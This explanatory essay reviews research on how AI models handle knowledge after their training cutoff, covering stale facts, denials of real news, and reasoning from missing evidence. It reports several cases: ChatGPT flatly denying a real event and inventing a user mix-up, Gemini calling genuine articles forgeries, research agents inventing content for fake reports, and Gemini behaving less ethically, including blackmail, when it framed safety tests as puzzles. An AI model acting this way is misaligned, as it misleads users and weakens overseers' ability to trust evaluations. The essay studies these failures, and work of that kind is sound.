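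A multiple-choice test makes it easier to separate outdated knowledge from guessing. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 questions about changes in medical guidelines. Each offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15% and the two wrong alternatives a combined 3%. If its mistakes had been random guesses, it would have chosen one of the two wrong alternatives about twice as often as the outdated recommendation.

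The same test shows that a more cautious model can be right less often. GPT-4o chose the outdated option only 8% of the time, but it chose "I don't know" 37% of the time and the right answer 45%. GPT-4.1 never chose "I don't know", and it chose the right answer 71% of the time and the outdated option 17%.

Accuracy in this test declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff, but *LLMLagBench* found abrupt drops on its news questions. One likely reason is that a news event gets most of its coverage within days, and little older text contradicts it. When a guideline is replaced, years of text about the old one remain.

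Software allows a cleaner comparison because a new version of a library (a package of ready-made code) changes some functions and leaves others alone. *LibEvoBench* (2026) compares how well models use changed and unchanged functions from the same releases. Scores for unchanged functions stayed level however new the release was, but scores for changed functions fell by 4.8 points across releases before the model's training cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Even models whose training data ended after every release in the test did worse on changed functions, and the gap was largest for the newest releases. The paper attributes this to how much code using each version existed when the models were trained.

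Models also tend to pick old versions of libraries when they write code. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that the median version a model specified was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff, depending on the model. The lag was largest for a Qwen model with a January 2026 cutoff, whose median choice dated from June 2023. A typical library version chosen by that model would lack a function added in 2024. Some models specified versions released after their cutoffs, apparently by guessing the next version number.

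These software studies measure outdated code, not statements that a function doesn't exist. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier result with the same limitation, that models used deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against, at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. A model that rarely uses new functions will probably sometimes deny that they exist, but these figures don't measure how often.

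Giving a model the new information helps, though old information can still affect the answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98% of its answers but included everything the change required in only 78%. Incomplete answers weren't always wrong, as 92% of its answers were clinically correct.

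The most common revision added a recommendation missing from the old guideline, which is the closest match here to a "no" becoming a "yes". Zeng and colleagues examined one small model in more detail and found outdated content in 3% of its answers about additions, compared with 11% of its answers about changes to the strength or certainty of a recommendation. Additions may be easier partly because there is less old wording to carry over.

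### Why confidence doesn't reveal an outdated answer

An assistant could look up every answer in which it has low confidence, but this fails if it has high confidence in its outdated answers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal calculations contain a better sign that an answer is outdated.

They used Wikidata, a public database, to trace who had led governments, coached sports teams, chaired organisations and owned companies or other assets over time. From these records they made 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each asking about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. A fact counts as changed for a given model if the person or organisation in the role at the model's cutoff differs from the one in the database in April 2026. They tested six models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024,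 and sorted the answers into categories. These examples come from Llama 2:

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | What the model answered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right name | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone whose time in the role ended before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, when it was Sharp |
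| Stale recall | Yes | Someone whose time in the role ended before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when it was Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Whoever held the role at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when it was Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that the records don't list for that role | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when it was Jelavić |

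The six models together gave 396 obsolete-current answers and 454 cases of stale recall. More than half of these outdated answers were therefore already out of date at the cutoff, which fits the evidence that older text outweighs newer text. Invented answers, categorised as confabulation, were more common than either, at 2,139, although some of these may be real names that were missing from the records or that the matching software failed to recognise.

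As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Elbadry and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A high score predicts that the fact the question asks about has changed since the cutoff. They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They used only questions about years after the cutoff, because otherwise the probe could do well just by detecting a late year in the question.

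They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A value of 1 means that every changed fact scores above every unchanged one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. One of these methods uses *entropy*, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word. An alarm based on entropy missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, and 31% of those answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Repeating the question didn't help much either, because the model tended to give the same outdated name.

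The probe can't detect a change that happened after the model's data ended, but it can detect things that make a change likely, such as how often the role changed hands in the past. Elbadry and colleagues built a rival method from that rate alone, using the same constant-hazard formula as the expiry calculation for "not yet" claims. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this method reached an AUROC of 0.71, better than any of the confidence-based methods. The probe reached 0.91 on the same questions, so the hidden states must contain more than the past rate of change. It is still unclear what else they contain.

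The warning also seems to be separate from confidence. When Elbadry and colleagues removed the parts of the hidden states that their probes for correctness and uncertainty relied on, the AUROC for detecting changed facts moved by at most 0.002. They suggest that the model stores information about competing names but doesn't use it to produce the answer. Their evidence is incomplete. In one test, few or no answers changed when they removed a pattern from the hidden states, but that pattern was only related to the one used by the probe for changed facts.

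They then simulated an assistant that could check only 20% of its answers. Each method ranked the answers, and the simulation replaced the top fifth with the correct answers from the database. The probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, the method based on past changes caught 49%, and entropy at the first word of the answer caught 45%. Random checking would catch 20%. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with the probe and 73.0% with entropy. A real assistant would gain less, because its searches would sometimes fail or return the wrong answer.

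All six models were small, with 2 to 9 billion weights, and their weights were openly available. A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which a company has for its own models but users of a commercial chatbot normally don't. The probe did work on some kinds of fact it wasn't trained on. When Elbadry and colleagues expanded the data to 18 kinds and tested each one with a probe trained on the other 17, the average AUROC was 0.82.

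None of this tests claims of the form "there is no X". Every question asked who held a role or title, or about a similar relation. The data left out any year with nobody on record, so the correct answer was never "nobody". Applying the results to a statement such as "CSS has no parent selector" is an inference.

The probe would probably also do worse on such statements because many outdated negative claims concern something that had never happened before, like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The closest match in the data is the 8% of questions about facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. The method based on past changes is useless for these questions, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.78. With the same 20% budget, the probe caught 48% of the outdated facts in this group, and entropy caught 44%.

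## Why do assistants deny recent events, even when shown evidence?

An assistant with outdated knowledge can also reject correct news from a user. On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired asked four assistants why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and also tried Perplexity, a search product that advertises "real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results at length.

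ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and the user had probably made "a mix-up with real events", perhaps because of sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity said credible reporting did not support the premise of the question. It added that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", which was true but didn't answer a question about January 2026.

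ChatGPT's reply combined a false denial with an invention, since the user was not confused and the explanation of the confusion was made up.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that Claude and Google's assistant got the question right. Wired's remark that ChatGPT "did not course-correct" suggests that at least one of the others started badly and then corrected itself. Marcus blames the errors on language models being stuck at the time of their training. That explains why ChatGPT had no information about the capture, but not why it denied that the capture had happened when it could have said that it had no information about January 2026.

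When Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours later, it no longer made the mistake, and he supposed that OpenAI had patched it. A commenter on Slashdot offered the simpler explanation that the assistants were by then searching the web. Republic World (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok about the capture in the following days and found most of them accurate. Wired's test shows that assistants can deny a major event hours after it happens, but not how often they do, because it consisted of one question asked on one morning.

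### When the evidence makes no difference

Showing an assistant a news report may not change its answer. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reproduces an account by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 and couldn't persuade it that the year was 2025. He gave the model news articles and images, and it called them all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It listed the "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were forgeries, and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as further signs of forgery.

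Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted that he had been right. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024.

Trusting a search tool more than pasted text makes some sense, because a user can easily forge an article but not a whole set of search results. But the model invented specific flaws in genuine articles, when it could have just said that it couldn't check them. A more obvious explanation than an elaborate forgery was that time had passed. People always use a model after its training data end, so dates later than the cutoff should be normal.

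Users of the previous version had similar trouble. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user describes asking for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on company networks. The model kept attributing the fault to an incorrect system date. The date was right, but a user who didn't realise the model assumed it was 2024 could waste time trying to fix a date problem that didn't exist.

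### Real events treated as fiction or as a test

Karpathy could see that the model disbelieved him. Alice Blair, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, found similar disbelief where most users wouldn't look, in Gemini 3's *chain of thought*. This is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers, which Google shows in summarised form. When Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue of the newsletter, it treated the text in its reasoning as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and placed the scores of GPT-5, a real model, in an "imagined future". It then returned its edits without mentioning this.

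*Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* collects several such reports. One user saw doubts about the date in a substantial share of coding sessions, including doubts about web search results, so turning on search doesn't always solve the problem. Blair also found that Gemini often gave a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, its estimate of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10% to 65%.

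Blair suspects that Google trained the model so heavily on evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere, and that Google left the habit in place because it raised test scores. This is speculation, and the reports come from individuals who noticed something odd, so they don't show how often it happens.

This habit matters for safety because researchers often test models in invented situations. In one widely used scenario, a model working for a fictional company reads emails showing that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Researchers then see whether the model blackmails him. They want to know what it would do in real use, but it may behave differently if it treats the situation as unreal in its reasoning.

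Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this in three sets of scenarios, including the blackmail one. Another language model read Gemini's full reasoning and classified whether it treated the situation as contrived and, if so, as what. Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In some blackmail runs, its reasoning described blackmail as the solution to the puzzle.

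The team notes that this correlation doesn't prove the framing caused the behaviour. None of the scenarios tested disbelief about recent news, so the connection to Blair's newsletter is an inference. Still, if the pattern carries over, a model that mistakes a real request for fiction might behave less ethically than its developers expect. The results also make safety tests harder to interpret. If suspicion always improved behaviour, a test score would be a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. Since suspicion can apparently accompany worse behaviour too, the score may overstate or understate that misbehaviour.

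### Fact-checking claims from after the cutoff

Benchmarks for automated fact-checking provide larger samples. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *RealFactBench*, asked seven models to label claims true, false or "Unknown", and compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. They measured success with a correlation that is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing. These are the results for four of the models:

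| Model | Correlation, before 2024 | Correlation, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | −0.02 | 8% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 11% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.29 | 6% | 9% |

Llama, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did no better than guessing on the newer claims. They abstained more often, but still gave a verdict on about 70% of them. The cutoff may not account for the whole drop, because the older group could contain more general knowledge that doesn't change. Yang and colleagues don't report how many wrong verdicts rejected true claims and how many accepted false ones.

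*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found a more favourable result. GPT-4o's performance did not drop on claims made after its cutoff, even when the analysis included only those that seemed to need later knowledge, though GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to answer more often. One possible reason for the better result is that new claims can be about old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that models could judge some recently fact-checked claims using information that predated their cutoffs, or by combining several older facts. A benchmark with many such claims will make models look better at judging recent events than they are.

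*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) does separate the two errors. It gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, single passages from genuine and invented news articles, along with the date, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged between 92% and 100% of the invented passages as fabricated, but they also flagged between 20% and 68% of the genuine ones, and 46% overall.

A model's judgment that an article is fabricated is therefore weak evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles are fabricated, and a model flags 96 of them along with 414 (46%) of the 900 genuine ones. About four in five of the articles it flags are then genuine.

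The models in this test rejected true news far more often than they accepted false news, though the question may have encouraged suspicion. When asked to forecast an event using sources that included an invented article, the models made the opposite mistake and based their forecasts on the article. The same lack of knowledge can therefore make a model too suspicious or too trusting, depending on what the user asks it to do.

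*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested newer models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as who runs PayPal. A model with outdated knowledge can reject the true claim that Enrique Lores is the chief executive, or endorse the outdated claim that Alex Chriss still is. The paper's counts, published to see whether models fail on the same questions, allow a rough comparison of these two errors. Across seven model set-ups, models wrongly rejected true claims in 568 of 2,640 cases (22%) and wrongly endorsed outdated ones in 490 of 2,627 (19%).

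Those rates are close, and the counts may mix answers given with and without search. Accepting an outdated claim also differs from falling for a hoax, because the same old knowledge leads a model to accept the outdated claim and reject the new one. So the evidence shows that wrong rejections are common when a model has to judge news without a way to check it, but not that models generally reject true news more often than they accept false news.

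### Weighing the explanations

The most obvious explanation is that old knowledge outweighs new evidence. Walters and colleagues tested this with 50 footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Without any evidence in the prompt, Google's Gemma 4 31B agreed in 25 of 50 cases that the player was still at their old club. When the prompt included the player's current Wikipedia page, it never did. Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model, still agreed in 8 of 49 cases when given the page.

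The researchers also measured how strongly each layer of three models favoured the old and new clubs. When Qwen3 8B answered wrongly, the new club scored higher partway through the upper layers, but the old one scored higher by the last few. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old one's enough. However, the prompts also stated the old club as a fact, so the page had to outweigh that statement as well as anything the model had learned in training.

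Strong stored knowledge explains why a model starts out wrong, and sometimes why it stays wrong. It doesn't explain why Gemini 3 called real articles forgeries when a Gemma model accepted a page about a transfer. The transfer was also an ordinary event that changed one fact, whereas Karpathy was asking Gemini 3 to accept a year of news.

A missing or wrong date is another possible cause. Karpathy thought he had been given a version with an outdated *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. But Blair's version had the correct date in its system prompt, and treated that date as part of the fiction. Walters and colleagues also gave the date in every prompt, yet without search the models judged only 46% to 58% of the claims correctly, excluding abstentions. Guessing would get about half right. Denials can therefore occur even when the model is given the correct date,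 though a wrong date may well make them more likely.

Training against misinformation may explain the form of ChatGPT's reply about Maduro. Developers want a model to correct users who ask about a car that was never made or repeat a conspiracy theory. A good correction rejects the false premise and explains where the mistake came from. ChatGPT followed this pattern even though the user's premise was true. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) includes a test for "over-rebuttal", which checks whether training against invention and conspiracy theories has led a model to contradict users who are right. The test's example of a serious failure is a reply that photosynthesis "is not a well known scientific term".

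Teaching a model to spot misinformation can make it rate true claims as less believable. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to play survey respondents and rate the believability of claims about events after their cutoffs, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the models first received a briefing on persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing lowered the average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower the rating of false ones.

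When Guo and colleagues added a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false, the same model rated true claims higher and false claims lower than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini benefited from the briefing even without the reminder. So teaching a model to be suspicious can make it reject true claims, but doesn't always. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of training.

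Developers also try to make models resist *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text on a web page or in a document to manipulate any model that reads it. A model that has learned to distrust strange text might plausibly be more likely to distrust strange news, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

Assistants probably deny recent events because their outdated knowledge gives them the wrong answer and a learned habit of correcting users leads them to state it confidently. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of one model that differ only in how they were trained to respond to false premises.

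### When doubt is reasonable

Some scepticism is justified, because people do show assistants fakes. After the capture of Maduro, for example, EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* used a tool that detects hidden watermarks to show that some of the viral photographs came from Google's AI tools. PolitiFact also found fake images and videos of the aftermath, including clips of celebrations in which objects vanish. A model would have been right to call those pictures fake, but a fake picture of an event doesn't mean the event didn't happen.

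Assistants also need to resist false claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. But Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Making assistants believe whatever users tell them would make this problem worse.

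But being suspicious is less useful than finding the facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six assistants with web search on questions about the day's BBC news. The assistant that spotted the most false premises caught 80% of them but came second in accuracy on those questions. The most accurate assistant caught 59% and made up for it by retrieving better information.

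An assistant that can't search has to judge how likely the user's report is to be true. Its failure to remember an event from after its cutoff isn't evidence either way, but a user's mention of the event is evidence that it happened. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that US forces would capture a foreign president in the period since the cutoff. Suppose also that users would mention the capture in one conversation in 100 if it had happened, and in one in 100,000 if it hadn't. Once a user mentions it, the chance that it happened is about 50%. If a popular hoax made false mentions ten times as common, the chance would be about 9%, and a flat denial would still be wrong about one time in eleven.

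A reasonable reply would say when the assistant's training data end and that the assistant can neither confirm nor rule out the capture. An assistant with a search tool should search before answering. Without one, it can suggest a news agency to check and still help with the user's task, stating that it is assuming the report is true. The model could have edited Blair's newsletter for clarity without deciding whether GPT-5 existed. A user who wants to sell shares because of the news needs a clearer warning to confirm it first.

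## When does finding nothing justify saying that nothing exists?

An assistant that looks for a paper, a report or a news event and finds nothing has to choose between "no" and "I can't tell". *When Absence Is Evidence* sets out a rule for this choice. The assistant may answer "no" only if its evidence is complete and covers the whole scope of the question. Otherwise it should answer "unknown".

The paper's example is an invented conference called MLConf. A user asks whether any MLConf 2024 paper, in any track, had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The assistant has a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer depends on what the list is:

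- If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown", because the search may have left out other papers.
- If it is the official index of titles for the whole conference, the answer is "no".
- If it is the official index for the main track only, the answer is "unknown", because a paper in another track may have the phrase in its title.

The titles are the same each time, so reading them more carefully won't help. The assistant has to compare the source of the list with the question. The main-track index would justify a "no" if the user had asked only about the main track. In general, "no" requires S(q) ⊆ S(E), where S(q) is everything the question asks about and S(E) is everything the evidence covers completely.

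This rule is stricter than the Bayes calculation, in which a good but incomplete search can make "no" very likely. The strictness makes sense when a wrong "no" could hurt someone, as with a question about whether a drug label contains a certain warning. For everyday questions, "probably not" is often the most useful reply, but the paper's test doesn't include that option.

### Testing the rule

The paper's benchmark, CROWN-QA, contains 2,500 matched pairs of invented cases about student records, grant rules, drug contraindications, legal rules and conference papers. Both cases in a pair have the same question and facts, and the facts never include the thing the question asks about. The right answer is "no" in the case where the evidence is complete for the question, and "unknown" in the other, where the evidence is partial or complete only for a different scope. Always answering "no" therefore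 gets exactly one case right in every pair.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, which have about 9 and 12 billion weights, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. When the prompt didn't explain the rule, all three answered "no" too readily. Over-closure, the share of "unknown" cases in which the model answered "no", was 37% for Qwen, 41% for Haiku and 76% for Gemma. Under-closure, the share of "no" cases in which the model answered "unknown", was 22% for Qwen, 12% for Haiku and 1% for Gemma. Qwen got both cases right in 43% of pairs, Haiku in 48% and Gemma in 23%. Flipping a coin for each case would get both right in 25% of pairs.

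The models handled evidence about the wrong scope better than partial evidence. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both cases in 13% of the wrong-scope pairs but 68% of the partial-evidence pairs. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The models did worst when the text only implied that the evidence was partial. In one pair, both versions give the same list of titles, but the complete version attributes it to the "master index" of the proceedings and the partial version to a "highlights digest". A digest leaves things out, but this isn't stated in the text. Across the four main prompts, no model detected this kind of incompleteness in more than 28% of cases. With the plain prompt, Gemma answered "no" to every question in this group, whatever the source.

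Some of the benchmark's answers may be debatable. The researchers set the correct labels when they built the cases and inspected a sample, but they report no human scores. Some readers might reasonably take a "briefing summary" to be complete. That could explain part of the low score, but not why Gemma treated a digest and a master index alike.

### Why better instructions mostly moved the errors

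The researchers then tried prompts that stated the rule, some with further instructions. This table gives over-closure first and under-closure second:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default when unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
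| Rule, with a second look at the first answer | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |

Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning together raised the share of pairs with two right answers to 68% for Qwen, 80% for Haiku and 71% for Gemma. Most of the other changes reduced one error but increased the other. Asking Qwen to recheck its answers cut its over-closure from 27% to 9% but raised its under-closure from 13% to 42%. The same instruction made Gemma answer "no" more often.

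Telling a model to be careful can make it answer "no" less often without making it much better at distinguishing complete sources from partial ones. In the cases with implied coverage, Qwen with the rule alone answered "no" for 90% of the complete sources and 80% of the partial ones, a difference of 10 percentage points. After a second look, it answered "no" for 54% of the complete sources and 42% of the partial ones, a difference of 12 points.

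Average accuracy can also hide new mistakes. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen's accuracy rose by 35 points on evidence explicitly described as incomplete, but fell by 11 points on evidence with the wrong scope.

Another prompt asked for a "completeness certificate". The model had to write down what the question covered, then what the evidence covered and whether it was complete, and finally whether the evidence was complete for the question. This form makes it possible to see where a wrong answer first went wrong:

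| First wrong entry in the certificate | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question covers | 24% | 24% | 27% |
| What the evidence covers | 50% | 45% | 72% |
| The final judgment | 26% | 31% | 1% |

The most common mistake was to misdescribe the evidence. Gemma almost never described both scopes adequately and then drew the wrong conclusion. Its usual fault was to get the coverage of the evidence wrong, which made the final judgment wrong too. For such a model, more practice in applying the rule would probably help less than clearer information about the source. (The certificates record what the models wrote, which may differ from how they reached their answers.)

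The researchers also built 533 sets of three cases from real conference proceedings and American drug labels. In one set, the model must say whether the Warnings and Precautions section of the atropine label contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". It sees either the whole section, one subsection, or the label's "Highlights", a summary marked as incomplete.

Haiku recognised the Highlights as incomplete in 19% of the drug-label sets with the plain prompt and 96% with the certificate prompt. But the certificate didn't help with partial lists of conference papers, where Haiku had to infer that titles were missing. It answered "unknown" in 20% of those cases with the plain prompt and 12% with the certificate prompt.

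Qwen did much better on the same lists. With the certificate, it was right on 93% of the complete indexes and 92% of the partial lists. But when the prompt only stated the rule, it answered "unknown" every time, even for complete indexes. A prompt that works for one model and type of document may fail badly on another.

The study included no frontier model, so its error rates may not apply to the strongest assistants of late 2026. It also gave the models their evidence, so it doesn't measure how well an assistant finds sources or determines how complete they are.

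### Noticing what is missing

Partial lists are hard to recognise because missing entries leave no trace. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this problem by giving models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A short conventional program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

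Each model received an F1 score, which falls if the model overlooks missing lines or reports lines as missing when they are still there. A perfect answer scores 100%. Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning had the highest average of the 14 models, at 71%. It scored 95% on numbers and 87% on poems, but only 31% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%.

The three models that Fu and colleagues tested were much better at finding lines added to poems than lines deleted from them. They scored about 99.5% when the added lines came from Harry Potter, and between 30% and 74% on deleted lines.

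Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism that lets a language model use other parts of its input as it processes each part. The model can attend to an added line but not to a deleted one. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40% to 62%.

This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look, which would help a person comparing two long poems too. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

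The problem matters when one AI system checks another's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines AI judges that review AI-written medical notes. A judge can quote a wrong dose from a note, but it can't quote something the note leaves out. A verification panel upheld 32% of the possible dose errors it received, but only 6% of the possible omissions. Markers can't help here, because anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

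An automated search for a better judging prompt found a partial remedy, which is to list the items that should be present and check for each one, instead of asking generally whether anything is missing. An assistant could find out whether any major browser lacks `:has()` in the same way, by listing the major browsers and checking each one. This method will still miss any item left off the list.

### A report that never existed

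In those tests, researchers gave the models all the evidence. *From Intent to Evidence* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which a system may have to look for evidence itself. Liu and colleagues tested 16 systems, including several deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write up what they find. One task asks for the core arguments of a report that Liu and colleagues made up, such as a Goldman Sachs report on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation. To pass, a system has to reject the premise instead of inventing arguments.

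The reasoning version of Qwen3 scored highest, at 96%, followed by Grok Deep Research at 83%. Gemini 3 Pro's deep research agent scored 9%, and Doubao with search scored lowest, at 4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 23 questions, so small differences mean little.

Search didn't reliably help. Qwen3 scored 96% in its reasoning version, 52% in its search version and 9% as a deep research agent. GPT-5 scored 61% in its reasoning version and 13% in its search version. One possible reason is that a search finds real pages about quantum encryption and about irrigation, and the system combines them into a plausible summary. Liu and colleagues didn't isolate this effect, and the versions may have differed in other ways.

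A high score doesn't prove that a system checks carefully, because every report in this task was fake. A system that denied the existence of any report it didn't recognise would score 100%, but it would also deny real reports published after its training cutoff. Pairing each fake report with an obscure real one would show whether a system makes this mistake.

Liu and colleagues want the system to conclude from an empty search that the report doesn't exist. That conclusion goes too far under the CROWN-QA rule, because a bank can send research to clients without putting it on the open web. "Almost certainly not" is still a sensible answer, but largely because the topic is so odd. The same empty search would be much weaker evidence against the existence of a Goldman Sachs report on interest rates.

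Another task in the same benchmark asks for one figure, such as the size of a fund's largest holding, from each of several real reports, some of which don't give it. A system could establish with certainty that the figure was missing from a report by reading the whole report, but all 16 systems scored 0% on the task.

Liu and colleagues argue that the pressure to fill every row of a table leads systems to invent the missing figures. That is plausible, but a system could also fail this task because it couldn't find the reports or misread one of them, and the pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish these causes.

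### What "open" meant on a list of mathematical problems

People also conclude too much from searches that find nothing. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many scattered through old papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom started a website to catalogue them and record which were solved. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that modern methods would resolve many of the obscure ones and leave a core of interesting, difficult problems.

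In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Olson (2025) quotes the post, which Weil later deleted, in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, to problems that a website still listed as open. Marcus points out in *Erdosgate* that many people took "found a solution" to mean that the model had worked out an original one.

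The label "open" also caused confusion. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rough definition, under which "open" meant in practice that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. The label therefore meant that a search had found nothing, but Weil used it in the post to claim that nobody had solved the problem.

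Olson writes that the model presented other people's answers as its own. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that the prompts told GPT-5 to search for solutions even though the site listed the problems as open, and that the model returned references the researchers could check. On this account, the model did what they asked, and the misleading claim was in the announcement.

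The old solution to problem 339 was hard to find because Erdős and Ronald Graham had posed the problem in a 100-page paper full of others. About 700 later works cite that paper, and anyone following the citations would have had to work out which works dealt with this problem. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

Erdős Problem 515 concerns entire functions, a class of smooth functions of complex numbers. The question is whether there is always a path to infinity along which certain integrals stay finite. The paper that settles it proves a more general result about "subharmonic" functions and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, so a search for the problem's wording would probably have missed it.

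Problem 1043 is whether a certain kind of region, defined by a polynomial, always casts a shadow of length 2 or less on some straight line. Pommerenke showed in a 1961 paper that it does not, by giving an example whose shadow is longer than 2.38 in every direction. The answer is in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the supporting work is in an earlier paper in German. The remark was overlooked even in a published review of the 1961 paper.

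Keyword searches could easily miss solutions like these, so finding nothing was weak evidence that the problems were unsolved. GPT-5 helped because it could recognise a result that used different words for the same idea.

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues checked the list on a larger scale by running an AI agent from Google DeepMind on all 700 problems still listed as open on the site. Human experts checked the output and found that 13 problems had answers that were correct and addressed what Erdős meant. Nine of those problems already had a solution in the literature. The agent had located five of the published solutions and rediscovered the other four, apparently on its own.

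Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed "open" because of obscurity rather than difficulty. This doesn't show that most of the 700 problems were already solved, because the agent was more likely to succeed on problems that were easy or already had a published solution.

Feng and colleagues found it harder to search the literature for earlier solutions than to check the proofs. They once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier ones. A 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues describe their count of new results as an upper limit.

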